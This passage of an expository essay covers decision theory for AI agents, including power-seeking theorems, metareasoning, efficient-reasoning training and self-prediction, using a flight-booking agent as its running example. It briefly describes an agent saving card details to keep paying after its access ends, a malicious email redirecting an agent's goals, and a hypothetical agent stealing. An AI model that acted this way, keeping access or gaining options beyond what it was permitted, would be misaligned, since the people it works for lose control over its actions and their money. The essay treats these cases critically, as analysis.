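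The theorem also assumes an optimal policy and a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. The booking agent can't see the airline's seat plan or what the traveller is thinking, and its policy isn't optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to nearly optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

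Even for optimal agents, the choice that keeps more options open isn't always best for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one path keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, while another keeps only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. The second path is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first would be a detour.

An agent also gains nothing from options it can't find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a person has the power to win. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With the random rewards used above, the agent's usable POWER is 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and rises to 5/6 if it learns to reach all five.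 Getting better at thinking of options therefore increases an agent's power even when its surroundings stay the same.

This complicates McCarthy's wish for robots that notice they have too few possibilities and arrange to have more. A booking agent that asks the company for a way to cancel tickets is doing what he had in mind. An agent that saves the card details so it can still pay after its access ends has also increased its options. The second action would score well on both POWER and empowerment, since neither measure depends on what the agent is permitted to do.

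One response is to have the agent protect other people's options. Turner and colleagues cite research on games in which agents behaved as adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also measures a person's empowerment given how a robot behaves. By that standard, the booking agent would have a reason to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket, because the purchase limits what the traveller can do.

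### When fewer options are better

An extra option can't hurt an agent that has fixed goals, predicts perfectly and chooses without time or effort, as long as nobody else reacts to its having the option. This is because the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best from a smaller one. McCarthy noticed that people nevertheless sometimes reduce their own choices, for example by burning their bridges or promising to love someone until death.

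He gave two possible reasons, though he found the conditions too difficult to formalise. One is that a commitment can bring an immediate benefit. The airline sells the ordinary Lisbon ticket for less than the flexible one partly because the buyer gives up the right to a refund. A traveller who is certain to go saves money and loses little by giving up that right.

People may also want fewer options because they fear their future preferences will differ from their present ones. Something similar can happen to an AI agent if a malicious email changes what it is trying to do. The harness rule that refuses payments above 300 euros limits what the agent can spend if someone tricks it, though the rule will sometimes block a 340-euro flight that the traveller would have been glad to take.

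## Choosing what to think about and when to stop

Before the booking agent pays for either Lisbon flight, it could add up the full cost of the Wednesday trip, reread the calendar entry, or check its reasoning for mistakes. It could also pay immediately. Besides its tool calls, an agent can choose among computations, which are steps that change what it believes and perhaps, as a result, what it does. Computations take time and money, so the agent has to choose which ones to perform and when to stop and act. Reasoning about that choice is called metareasoning.

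### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard theory around 1990. They define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the computation's cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

VOC(c, b) = E[max EU(a | b′)] − max EU(a | b) − cost(c)

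Here b is what the agent believes now, and b′ is what it will believe after computation c. Each "max" is the expected utility of the action a that looks best given those beliefs, and E averages over the computation's possible results.

Suppose option A is worth 6 for certain, and option B is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance. B is worth 5 on average, so an agent that has to choose now will take A and get 6. If the agent could first compute B's value, it would take B half the time, for 10, and A the other half, for 6. The average is 8, an improvement of 2. If performing the computation reduces the payoff by 1, the computation's value is 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent should perform it. If it reduces the payoff by 3, its value is −1 and the agent should take A at once.

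A computation is useful only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. If A were worth 11, learning B's value would be useless, because the agent would take A either way. The booking agent has no reason to look up Lisbon's city tax if no plausible figure would make the Thursday flight the better buy.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarizes a book chapter by Russell and Wefald and gives their ideal stopping rule. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until all the values are negative, then takes the action that currently looks best.

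Whether an option is worth thinking about also depends on the other options. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows this with three options. X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and Z has a known value. The agent can check the value of X or Y, and each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

| Value of Z | Best expected result without checking | Improvement from checking X | Improvement from checking Y |
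|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (take Y) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (take Y or Z) | 0.25 | 0.375 |

When Z is worth 0, checking only Y is pointless, because the agent would take Y even if it turned out to be worth 0.25. When Z is worth 1, the agent can fall back on Z if Y turns out to be worth less, so Y becomes the better option to check first. A rule that rates each option separately can't produce this switch, because X and Y haven't changed. Deciding what to think about can therefore require an agent to consider its options together.

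### Looking one step ahead

The formula is hard to apply exactly because some computations are useful only in combination with later ones. Russell and Wefald therefore estimated each computation's value as if the agent would act immediately afterwards.

This shortcut can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the agent can't learn B's value outright, but can buy hints about it for 0.1 each, and each hint is right 60 per cent of the time. After one encouraging hint, B is worth 6 on average, which is no better than A. A single hint can't improve the decision, so its value under the shortcut is −0.1, and an agent that looks only one step ahead never buys it. But after two encouraging hints, B is worth about 6.9. An agent that buys a second hint only when the first is encouraging gains 0.24 and pays 0.15 on average.

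Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut errs only in this direction. Whenever it favours another computation, the best possible policy would also continue.

### Thinking as a series of decisions

The scheme of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning is formally called a Markov decision process. A meta-level Markov decision process applies this scheme to thinking. The states are the agent's possible beliefs, and the actions are its computations plus one action that ends deliberation. Each computation gives a negative reward and moves the agent to a new belief. Stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of whichever ordinary action looks best at that point.

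*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. Each simulation the manager runs gives a rough estimate of the danger to one city, but there isn't time to run them all. The state is the manager's current estimate of the danger to each city. The actions are to run another simulation for a particular city, or to stop and give the evacuation orders.

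Using this description, Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the example with A and B, perfect information has a value of 2, so if each hint carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should request no more than 20 hints on average.

A single run can still last much longer. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the second option. Whenever its simulated successes and failures are equal in number, it has the same beliefs as when it started. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again, however many simulations the agent has already run. An agent that reasons perfectly may therefore, through bad luck, use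 more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. A harness that stops every run after twenty tool calls will prevent this, but it will also cut off some runs that were worth continuing.

### The regress objection

Choosing a computation itself takes computation. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could deliberate before choosing an amount, so a full description of their decision should include the ways they could deliberate. But they could also deliberate about which of those ways to use, which adds another level, and so on without end. The effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits soon diminish. If a choice is rational only when the agent has chosen rationally at every higher level, it is unclear how anyone with limited time could choose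 rationally.

Even one level of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform, can take too much computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, acknowledge that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that if an agent already reasons well, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer. A limited amount of metareasoning can do better than either.

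The usual reply is that an agent doesn't need to choose its computations perfectly and can follow a quick rule that it learned earlier or got from its designer. Russell and Subramanian propose a standard called bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment, taking into account the time each spends computing. Such a program may use a crude stopping rule that it never evaluates, which ends the regress.

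This gives designers a goal, but it doesn't settle whether a particular choice was rational. Thorstad describes a traveller who takes the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. This is a sensible way to search, but it may miss a much better room for $100 that is six miles away. Many theorists would call the booking rational because it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad prefers to assess the search and the booking separately. This fits how we would judge a booking agent, since we could approve of how long it searched and still think it bought the wrong ticket.

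Experiments support the practical side of the reply. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) shows that the one-step shortcut is wrong in general. But a program that used the shortcut to play the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

Callaway and colleagues improved on the shortcut by learning, in advance, a formula that combines the one-step estimate, which is usually too low, with the value of perfect information, which is too high. In a task where the agent gathered evidence before making one prediction, the learned policy scored at most 5.2 per cent below the best possible policy. It did 20 per cent better on average than looking one step ahead. In the tornado problem, the method was still worthwhile after the researchers accounted for the computation used by the metareasoning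 itself.

### Judgement or habit

An agent can stop thinking at the right time without representing the computations it skips, just as a program can play tic-tac-toe by looking up moves in a table. It may have learned to stop when a question looks easy or when its reasoning has reached a typical length. If it does represent its possible computations, it should have some information about at least one that it doesn't perform. Its choice should also change when the expected result or resource use of a computation changes.

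A habit can be useful. *Do the right thing* (Furcy, 1999), a summary of another chapter by Russell and Wefald, notes the importance they gave to compilation, which turns slow reasoning into a faster process that leads to the same decisions. But a habit may fail when costs or tasks differ from those in training. If the price of a search rose a hundredfold, an agent with only a habit would keep searching as before.

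### Rewarding reasoning that earns its cost

De Sabbata and colleagues brought the value of computation into the training of language models. They treated a model's written reasoning as a series of computations and gave it the reward

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − 0.1 × l(z)

where x is the question, y the correct answer, z the reasoning, and l(z) its length in tokens. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning increases the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term charges 0.1 for every token.

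The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared this method with STaR, an earlier one that trains on any reasoning leading to a correct answer, regardless of its length.

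| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The method reduced the number of tokens by 23 to 32 per cent compared with STaR, with similar or slightly better accuracy. To find out whether the models had learned when to reason or only to reason less, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. With this method, the smaller model wrote 50 per cent less on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34 per cent less after STaR. For the larger model, the difference was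 36 per cent with both methods, so it had become briefer on easy and hard questions alike but no better at adjusting to difficulty.

The training procedure helps to explain this, because it compares pieces of reasoning only with each other and never with answering immediately, which would score 0 under the formula. Suppose a model initially gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 25 per cent. Even reasoning that made it certain would add only log 4, or about 1.4, which equals the penalty for 14 tokens. Anything longer scores lower than answering immediately, yet the method would still keep the best of the four attempts. The model therefore learns to prefer the shorter of two equally helpful pieces of reasoning, but it doesn't learn Russell and Wefald's stopping rule.

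The reward also depends on the correct answer and the finished reasoning, so it measures the value of computation in hindsight. The training doesn't require the model to predict this value before it starts, or to represent reasoning it doesn't write. We would expect these results from a well-trained habit. De Sabbata and colleagues didn't test agents, and they point out that testing them would require adding a penalty for tool use to the reward.

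### A learned decision to plan

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to decide at every turn whether it needs to plan. The model writes this decision in a stage of its text called the configurator, where it chooses to make a new plan, continue with an existing one, or act directly. A plan lists proposed actions and the situation the model expects after each.

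Deng and colleagues first recorded DeepSeek-V3.2 as it solved problems with a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter. Another language model read these records, marked which steps needed a plan, and wrote the plans. The researchers then trained a smaller model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, on 10,787 examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and use of the required format.

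The finished model solved 71.3 per cent of tasks across 11 benchmarks, using about 5,500 reasoning tokens per task. MiroThinker-v1.5-30B, a model of similar size without a configurator, solved 74.2 per cent using about 11,300. The two models differ in many ways, so tests that change only part of the training are more informative. Deng and colleagues ran several on a sample of 330 questions.

| Training | Reasoning tokens | Tasks solved |
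|---|---|---|
| Examples with selective planning | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| The same, but with a plan at every turn | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning, without added plans | 3,844 | 65.3% |
| Selective planning, then reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8% |

The model used about 10 per cent fewer tokens when it could skip plans than when it planned at every turn. But the model trained on the original reasoning, without any added plans, used even fewer tokens and solved almost as many tasks. So at this stage the configurator mostly cut tokens that the planning format had added.

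Reinforcement learning brought a larger improvement. The average plan became 22.8 per cent longer, measured in steps ahead, while the share of turns without a plan fell slightly, from 15.6 to 13.6 per cent. The model learned to look further ahead but not to plan more selectively, which is unsurprising because the reward did not penalise planning.

Deng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without the planning structure in an earlier version with 8 billion parameters. After 400 steps, the model with the structure solved 56.2 per cent of tasks, while the model without it solved 47.6 per cent and used more tokens. However, only the model with the structure had received the extra examples before reinforcement learning. When both received examples based on the same larger model's actions, the structure added between 1.2 and 3.5 percentage points before any reinforcement learning.

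The configurator does more than stop at a typical length, because it writes down a choice between planning and acting. But it learned to make this choice by copying labels that another model had assigned after reading the whole record. Deng and colleagues found that it sometimes planned too much on simple tasks, and they haven't tested its decisions separately. They could do so by rerunning individual turns with the opposite decision. If planning helped much less on turns where the configurator had skipped it than on turns where it had planned, that would show that its choices matched how useful planning was. Even then, the configurator might only be recognising familiar kinds of turn, without predicting what a plan would add.

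### Listing the next computations

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent that lists its possible computations and evaluates them before choosing. Their Meta-Reasoning Agent needs no extra training. One part, the controller, assigns work to other model calls or coding agents, called workers. It repeats four stages:

1. It assesses what the work so far has established.
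2. It proposes several things to do next, without being told how much of the budget remains.
3. It evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget and selects one.
4. It gives a worker instructions and the relevant earlier results, or stops and submits an answer.

Suppose the agent has a mathematical proof that depends on one doubtful step. It might propose checking that step, starting a new proof, or asking for a review of the whole argument. The second stage isn't given the budget, so that a promising idea can get onto the list even if it would use a lot of resources.

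Dahal and colleagues compared this with a Direct Control Agent, which has the same workers but chooses each action in a single call based on the full history. Both agents could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where they had to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The controller's calls counted towards the limit. The table gives each model's score with direct control, then with meta-reasoning.

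| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (long reasoning problems) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Meta-reasoning did better in all 12 comparisons. Some of the gains were small, such as Opus 4.8's gain of three puzzles out of 120 on ARC-AGI-2. But the overall advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was so consistent.

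The agents had equal call budgets but didn't use them equally. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18 per cent of its allowed calls, while meta-reasoning used nearly all of them with every model. Extra calls alone don't seem to explain the gain. When Opus 4.8 had a larger allowance, direct control went from 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 per cent. Dahal and colleagues warn that calls differ in length, so the comparison doesn't show which agent is more efficient.

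The regress objection applies when the budget is small. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored lower with meta-reasoning (56.6 per cent) than with direct control (62.7 per cent), because meta-reasoning used up calls that the agent needed for the task itself.

More thinking can also hurt even when the budget is large. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, meta-reasoning did worse than direct control, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that extra checking had cast doubt on answers that were already correct. In Russell and Wefald's theory, extra computation can't make choices worse on average, because the agent interprets each new result correctly and can keep its original choice. A language model can replace a right answer with a wrong one after further reasoning, so the value of a computation may be negative even if it uses no time or other resources.

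Of the systems described here, the Meta-Reasoning Agent most clearly represents its possible computations, because it writes them down, including those it then rejects. However, the harness requires this list. We also don't know how much the list contributes, because the comparison with direct control changes the stages, the memory and the summary of progress at once. The model estimates the values informally, and its written evaluation might not determine its choice. Researchers could test this by editing the list before the third stage, for example by adding a note that another worker has already checked the doubtful step. If the controller still ordered the check, it would probably be following a routine.

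It already decides when to stop partly by routine. On the three reasoning benchmarks, its instructions tell it to continue by default and to recommend stopping only if it is confident enough in an answer to let the run's result depend on it. This could explain some of its longer runs there, even if it never judged more work to be worthwhile.

### Recognising a simple task

An agent could also avoid wasted thinking by noticing at the start that a task is easy. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that spent several minutes rereading a website's files before replacing one icon with another. They measure this kind of waste as

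(actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

An agent that spends five times as much as necessary scores 4.

The proposed method, E3, estimates how much of a project the task involves, makes the smallest change that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. E3 succeeded on all 121 simulated editing tasks. Its cost was 85 per cent lower than that of a policy that read every file first, and 16 per cent lower than that of a stronger policy that adjusted its reading to what it found. However, the experiment used hand-written programs rather than language models, and E3 judged difficulty mainly from phrases such as "refactor across the codebase".

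E3's success depended more on recovering from mistakes than on recognising simple tasks. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions to avoid the phrases it relied on, E3 judged difficulty correctly on 67 per cent of tasks, down from 85 per cent. It still completed every task, and its cost rose by only 8.7 per cent. When they removed its ability to look further after a failed check, it completed only 85 per cent of the tasks.

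Yin and Feng also tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on five edits to a real software library, with three runs for each prompt. Even when told to read everything first, it opened an average of one of the ten files for the simplest edits and two to four for the others. With the E3 prompt, it used 18 per cent fewer tokens than with that thorough prompt, but only 4 per cent fewer than with an ordinary one. On the simplest edits, it used about the same number of tokens with all three prompts. GPT-4o apparently didn't need E3 to avoid reading the whole library, though five tasks are too few to show how well it judges difficulty in general.

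Starting small is safe only when the agent can undo its mistakes. The booking agent could read just Thursday's calendar entry at first and open others only if something doesn't fit, but it shouldn't buy a non-refundable ticket after checking so little.

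## Predicting one's own choice while deciding

The booking agent may be able to predict its choice while it is still deciding. Suppose it has records of its last 100 trips, and it bought the cheapest flight on 95 of them. It could conclude that it will almost certainly buy the Wednesday flight to Lisbon, which is the cheapest. It can still ask the traveller first, in the sense that if someone replaced its next output with a message to the traveller, the message would be sent. But it is less clear whether the agent can treat asking as an open option while predicting that it won't ask.

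### The betting argument

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this thesis. In the weak version, an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing among. In the strong version, it assigns those options no probabilities at all. Levi applies both versions only to the current choice and allows an agent to predict its future choices as it would predict someone else's.

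Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong version with an argument about bets:

1. An action is an option for an agent only if the agent regards taking it as a serious possibility.
2. An agent's probability for an event is its fair betting rate, which is the highest price it would pay for a bet on the event, divided by the prize.
3. While choosing, an agent would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that it will choose one of its best options.
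4. So if it has probabilities for its options, it is certain that it will choose one of the best, and by the first premise the others are not options.
5. But rules of rational choice should sometimes tell an agent to reject an option, and here they would have nothing to reject.

Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing among. He doesn't claim that this is incoherent, because someone could assign them and accept that the rules of rational choice never exclude any option.

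The third premise is the surprising one. Suppose the booking agent values buying the Wednesday flight at 60 and asking the traveller at 50. Someone offers it a bet that costs 90 and pays 100 if the agent buys the flight. The agent now has four options.

| | Buy the flight | Ask the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 60 + 100 − 90 = 70 | 50 − 90 = −40 |
| Refuse the bet | 60 | 50 |

The agent's best option is to take the bet and buy the flight whenever the bet costs less than 100. At exactly 100, the bet makes no difference. The betting rate is therefore 1, although the calculation never used the likelihood that the agent would buy the flight.

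In Spohn's version, an agent's willingness to bet on its own action depends on the net gain, not the odds. In an example from Rabinowicz, an agent would switch to a less attractive action for any gain above 4. If a bet on that action costs 10 and pays 15, the agent should take it, because the gain is 5. It should refuse a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, which has the same odds but a gain of only 2.

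Rabinowicz agrees that these bets don't measure belief, but he infers that probabilities can differ from betting rates, not that the probabilities don't exist. He also rejects Levi's third premise, because being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do each one. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is a chance of staying in the same lane. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure it will buy the flight shouldn't pay 100 for a bet that can return at most 100.

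Levi replies that the agent controls the whole combination, so it has no room for such doubts. If it does have doubts, he says, it is predicting and not deliberating. This reply seems to miss the point, because control guarantees that the agent will carry out whatever it chooses, but Rabinowicz's agent is unsure what it will choose.

Rabinowicz even describes a deal that could measure this uncertainty. The agent agrees to a price before learning whether it has to buy the bet or sell it. If it has no idea which, and wants to avoid an expected loss in either case, it will accept only if

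pS − C ≥ 0 and C − pS ≥ 0

where p is its probability for the action, S the prize and C the price. Both conditions hold only when p = C/S. The deal doesn't give the agent a reason to favour either action, because it doesn't know which side of the bet it will be on. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain, so the deal shows that the probability makes sense but not how to measure it in practice.

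### What a prediction is good for

Spohn's simpler argument is that agents have no use for these probabilities, because they pick the option they like most, however likely they were to pick it.

Rabinowicz answers that an agent should not discard a prediction it already has without a reason, and that the prediction may save effort. If the booking agent almost never chooses flights with two changes, it can spend less time on them, though it may also keep missing the rare trip where two changes would be best. Predictions can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known puzzle, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting in the city it predicted. The more the man leans towards Damascus, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better Aleppo looks. Once he leans towards Aleppo, Damascus starts to look better for the same reason.

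The philosopher Jim Joyce goes further and argues that deliberation requires self-prediction. Liu and Price describe his view in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). Joyce accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. An agent can avoid it by calculating an action's value without using the action's probability. But he thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are special because they are self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident of choosing it, and once the agent is certain, it has decided. Until then it may ignore other evidence about what it is likely to do. On this view, the booking agent's record of 95 cheap flights gives an onlooker reason to expect another one, but the agent can disregard that record.

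According to Liu and Price, Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce treats an agent's growing commitment to an action as partly a belief, while Levi's side calls it an intention. Liu and Price imagine a person whose digital assistant predicts their actions from past purchases and restaurant bookings. Whether the person has probabilities for their current options depends on whether the assistant counts as part of the agent. The same question arises if a developer adds a second model to the booking agent's harness to predict its next call.

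Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the thesis is false, and that the gaps it requires in an agent's probabilities would cause trouble throughout probability theory. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote one of his examples, where he chooses between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. He also finds it odd that onlookers could predict his choice when he couldn't, since he has all their evidence and more.

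Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. They imagine a detective who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now working through new evidence. She remembers the old figure, but it would be misleading to call it her present opinion. The example makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that an agent must have them, because a program can keep using its old estimate while it calculates a new one. For example, the booking agent could put a provisional entry in the calendar for the flight it expects to choose.

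Predicting a choice also differs from predicting whether one will succeed. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two people who each have a 30 per cent chance of running a marathon. One has kept only 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions, while the other has to win a place through a lottery. The outcome is up to only the first person, and Vavova thinks that person would be wrong to treat giving up as a matter of luck. The record can still help with planning, for instance by showing that the runner needs support. Similarly, a booking agent that often gets one of six connections wrong should plan to check each one, whether or not it decides to take on the trip.

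None of these arguments shows that an agent must stop predicting its choice in order to compare its options, but it must keep the prediction from affecting what it expects each option to lead to. This can be surprisingly hard for a program that reasons about its own code.

### The five-and-ten problem

The usual definition of conditional probability already causes a difficulty. The probability of result B given action A is

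P(B | A) = P(B & A) / P(A)

If an agent is certain that it won't do A, this ratio becomes 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't calculate the expected utility of A. Rabinowicz and others reply that an agent can have conditional probabilities without calculating them this way, but then it has to get them from somewhere else.

An agent that works out the results of its actions by logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its tiny universe, which pays out the value of the bill it takes. The agent spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater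 than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

This looks like a safe design, but if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five. The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. A system of proof can't in general show that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem covers the case where it can show this for one particular statement. If the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that":

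□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets five, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent will find it.
2. Five is more than nothing, so the agent's code makes it take the five.
3. The universe pays five, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
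5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because it has the code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The proof contains no error. P is true, but only because the agent never takes the ten. The agent needed to know what would happen if it took the ten, and a logical "if" doesn't express that. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the agent's mistake, and the agent never sees the ten dollars that would reveal it.

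People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows they will take it might think something absurd about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five", and still choose correctly. Such a belief does harm only when it is about the better option and leads the agent to reject it.

### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to have the agent look for short proofs first and act on whichever comparison it finds. This works in the simple universe, because the proof that choosing ten yields ten is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If a programmer rewrites the universe so that it behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that skips the analysis.

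Another approach is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since no computer is perfectly reliable. This removes the division by zero but can leave the agent with strange expectations. Suppose it would take the right path instead of the left only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be broken if it did. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example, in which the agent would pay a significant sum to be reset if it learned that it had taken the best action.

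Developers can instead make the agent try every action occasionally, so that it learns the results from experience. The agent mustn't be able to tell when it is about to do this, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take. One drawback is that the agent will sometimes take bad actions deliberately. Another is that an unpredictable action can have different results from a habitual one. They imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer won't hire an agent whose normal policy is to steal.

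Under the logical version of this rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it goes on to compare results. Suppose the agent could still prove that taking the ten yields nothing. It can also easily prove that taking the ten yields ten. Both can be true only if it doesn't take the ten, so it would have a proof that it won't. The rule would then make it take the ten, and the proof would be wrong. If the agent's proof system never proves anything false, its search can't find a proof that taking the ten yields nothing.

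This is an elegant solution to the five-and-ten problem, but it works only while the agent's assumptions are true. Suppose a developer tries to make a payment agent safer by adding the assumption that it never sends money to strangers. The agent can now prove that it won't send money to a stranger, so the rule makes it send money to one. The rule also requires an extra search, and a real agent can only check proofs up to some length.

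The agent could also avoid the problem by imagining a replacement for itself. To evaluate taking the ten, it works out how much a program that always takes the ten would receive. This is McCarthy and Hayes's method of cutting the output lines. It gives the right answer here, but the agent must know which part of the world to replace. Demski and Garrabrant argue that separating the agent from everything else is most of the work, and that it seems easy to us because we look at the problem from outside.

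Replacing only itself can also mislead an agent when the world contains a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each program holds fixed a probability p that the other will cooperate, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. Many decision theorists accept this result, since neither program can affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein think it shows the method is wrong, because the two programs can't act differently.

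### Finding out by deciding

The repairs that rely on unpredictability are meant to keep an agent from knowing its choice too early. In 2012 the physicist Seth Lloyd argued that computation itself often prevents this, because a decider can't in general work out its decision faster than by going through the decision process.

The reasoning resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program could predict any decider's decision on any problem in fewer steps than the decider needs. A decider could then run that program on itself and do the opposite of what the program predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so no such program can exist.

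*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the related claim that a free agent may be unpredictable even to someone with full information about it, and even if it doesn't choose at random. Demski and Garrabrant add that if an agent always does the opposite of what a predictor says it will do, the predictor can't tell the agent its prediction and still be right, though it could be right if it kept the prediction to itself.

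Lloyd's argument assumes that the decider is powerful enough to run any program, including one that predicts it, and that the prediction method has to work for every decider. Shortcuts are still possible in particular cases. The booking agent can know that its harness will block a 340-euro payment without considering any flights, and language models can predict some of their own short answers. The argument is about steps of computation, not seconds, so an outsider with a faster computer could simulate the agent and know its choice first.

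It therefore explains why an agent often doesn't know its choice in advance, but it doesn't prevent the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem never simulates itself. It decides by finding a proof, and it learns its choice from that same proof.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Another approach is to let the agent predict itself and build a theory of choice around those predictions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, do this with what they call embedded Bayesian agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, and predicts what it will observe after each action. An embedded one has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations:

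Ordinary agent: P(next observation | history, action)

Embedded agent: P(next action, next observation | history)

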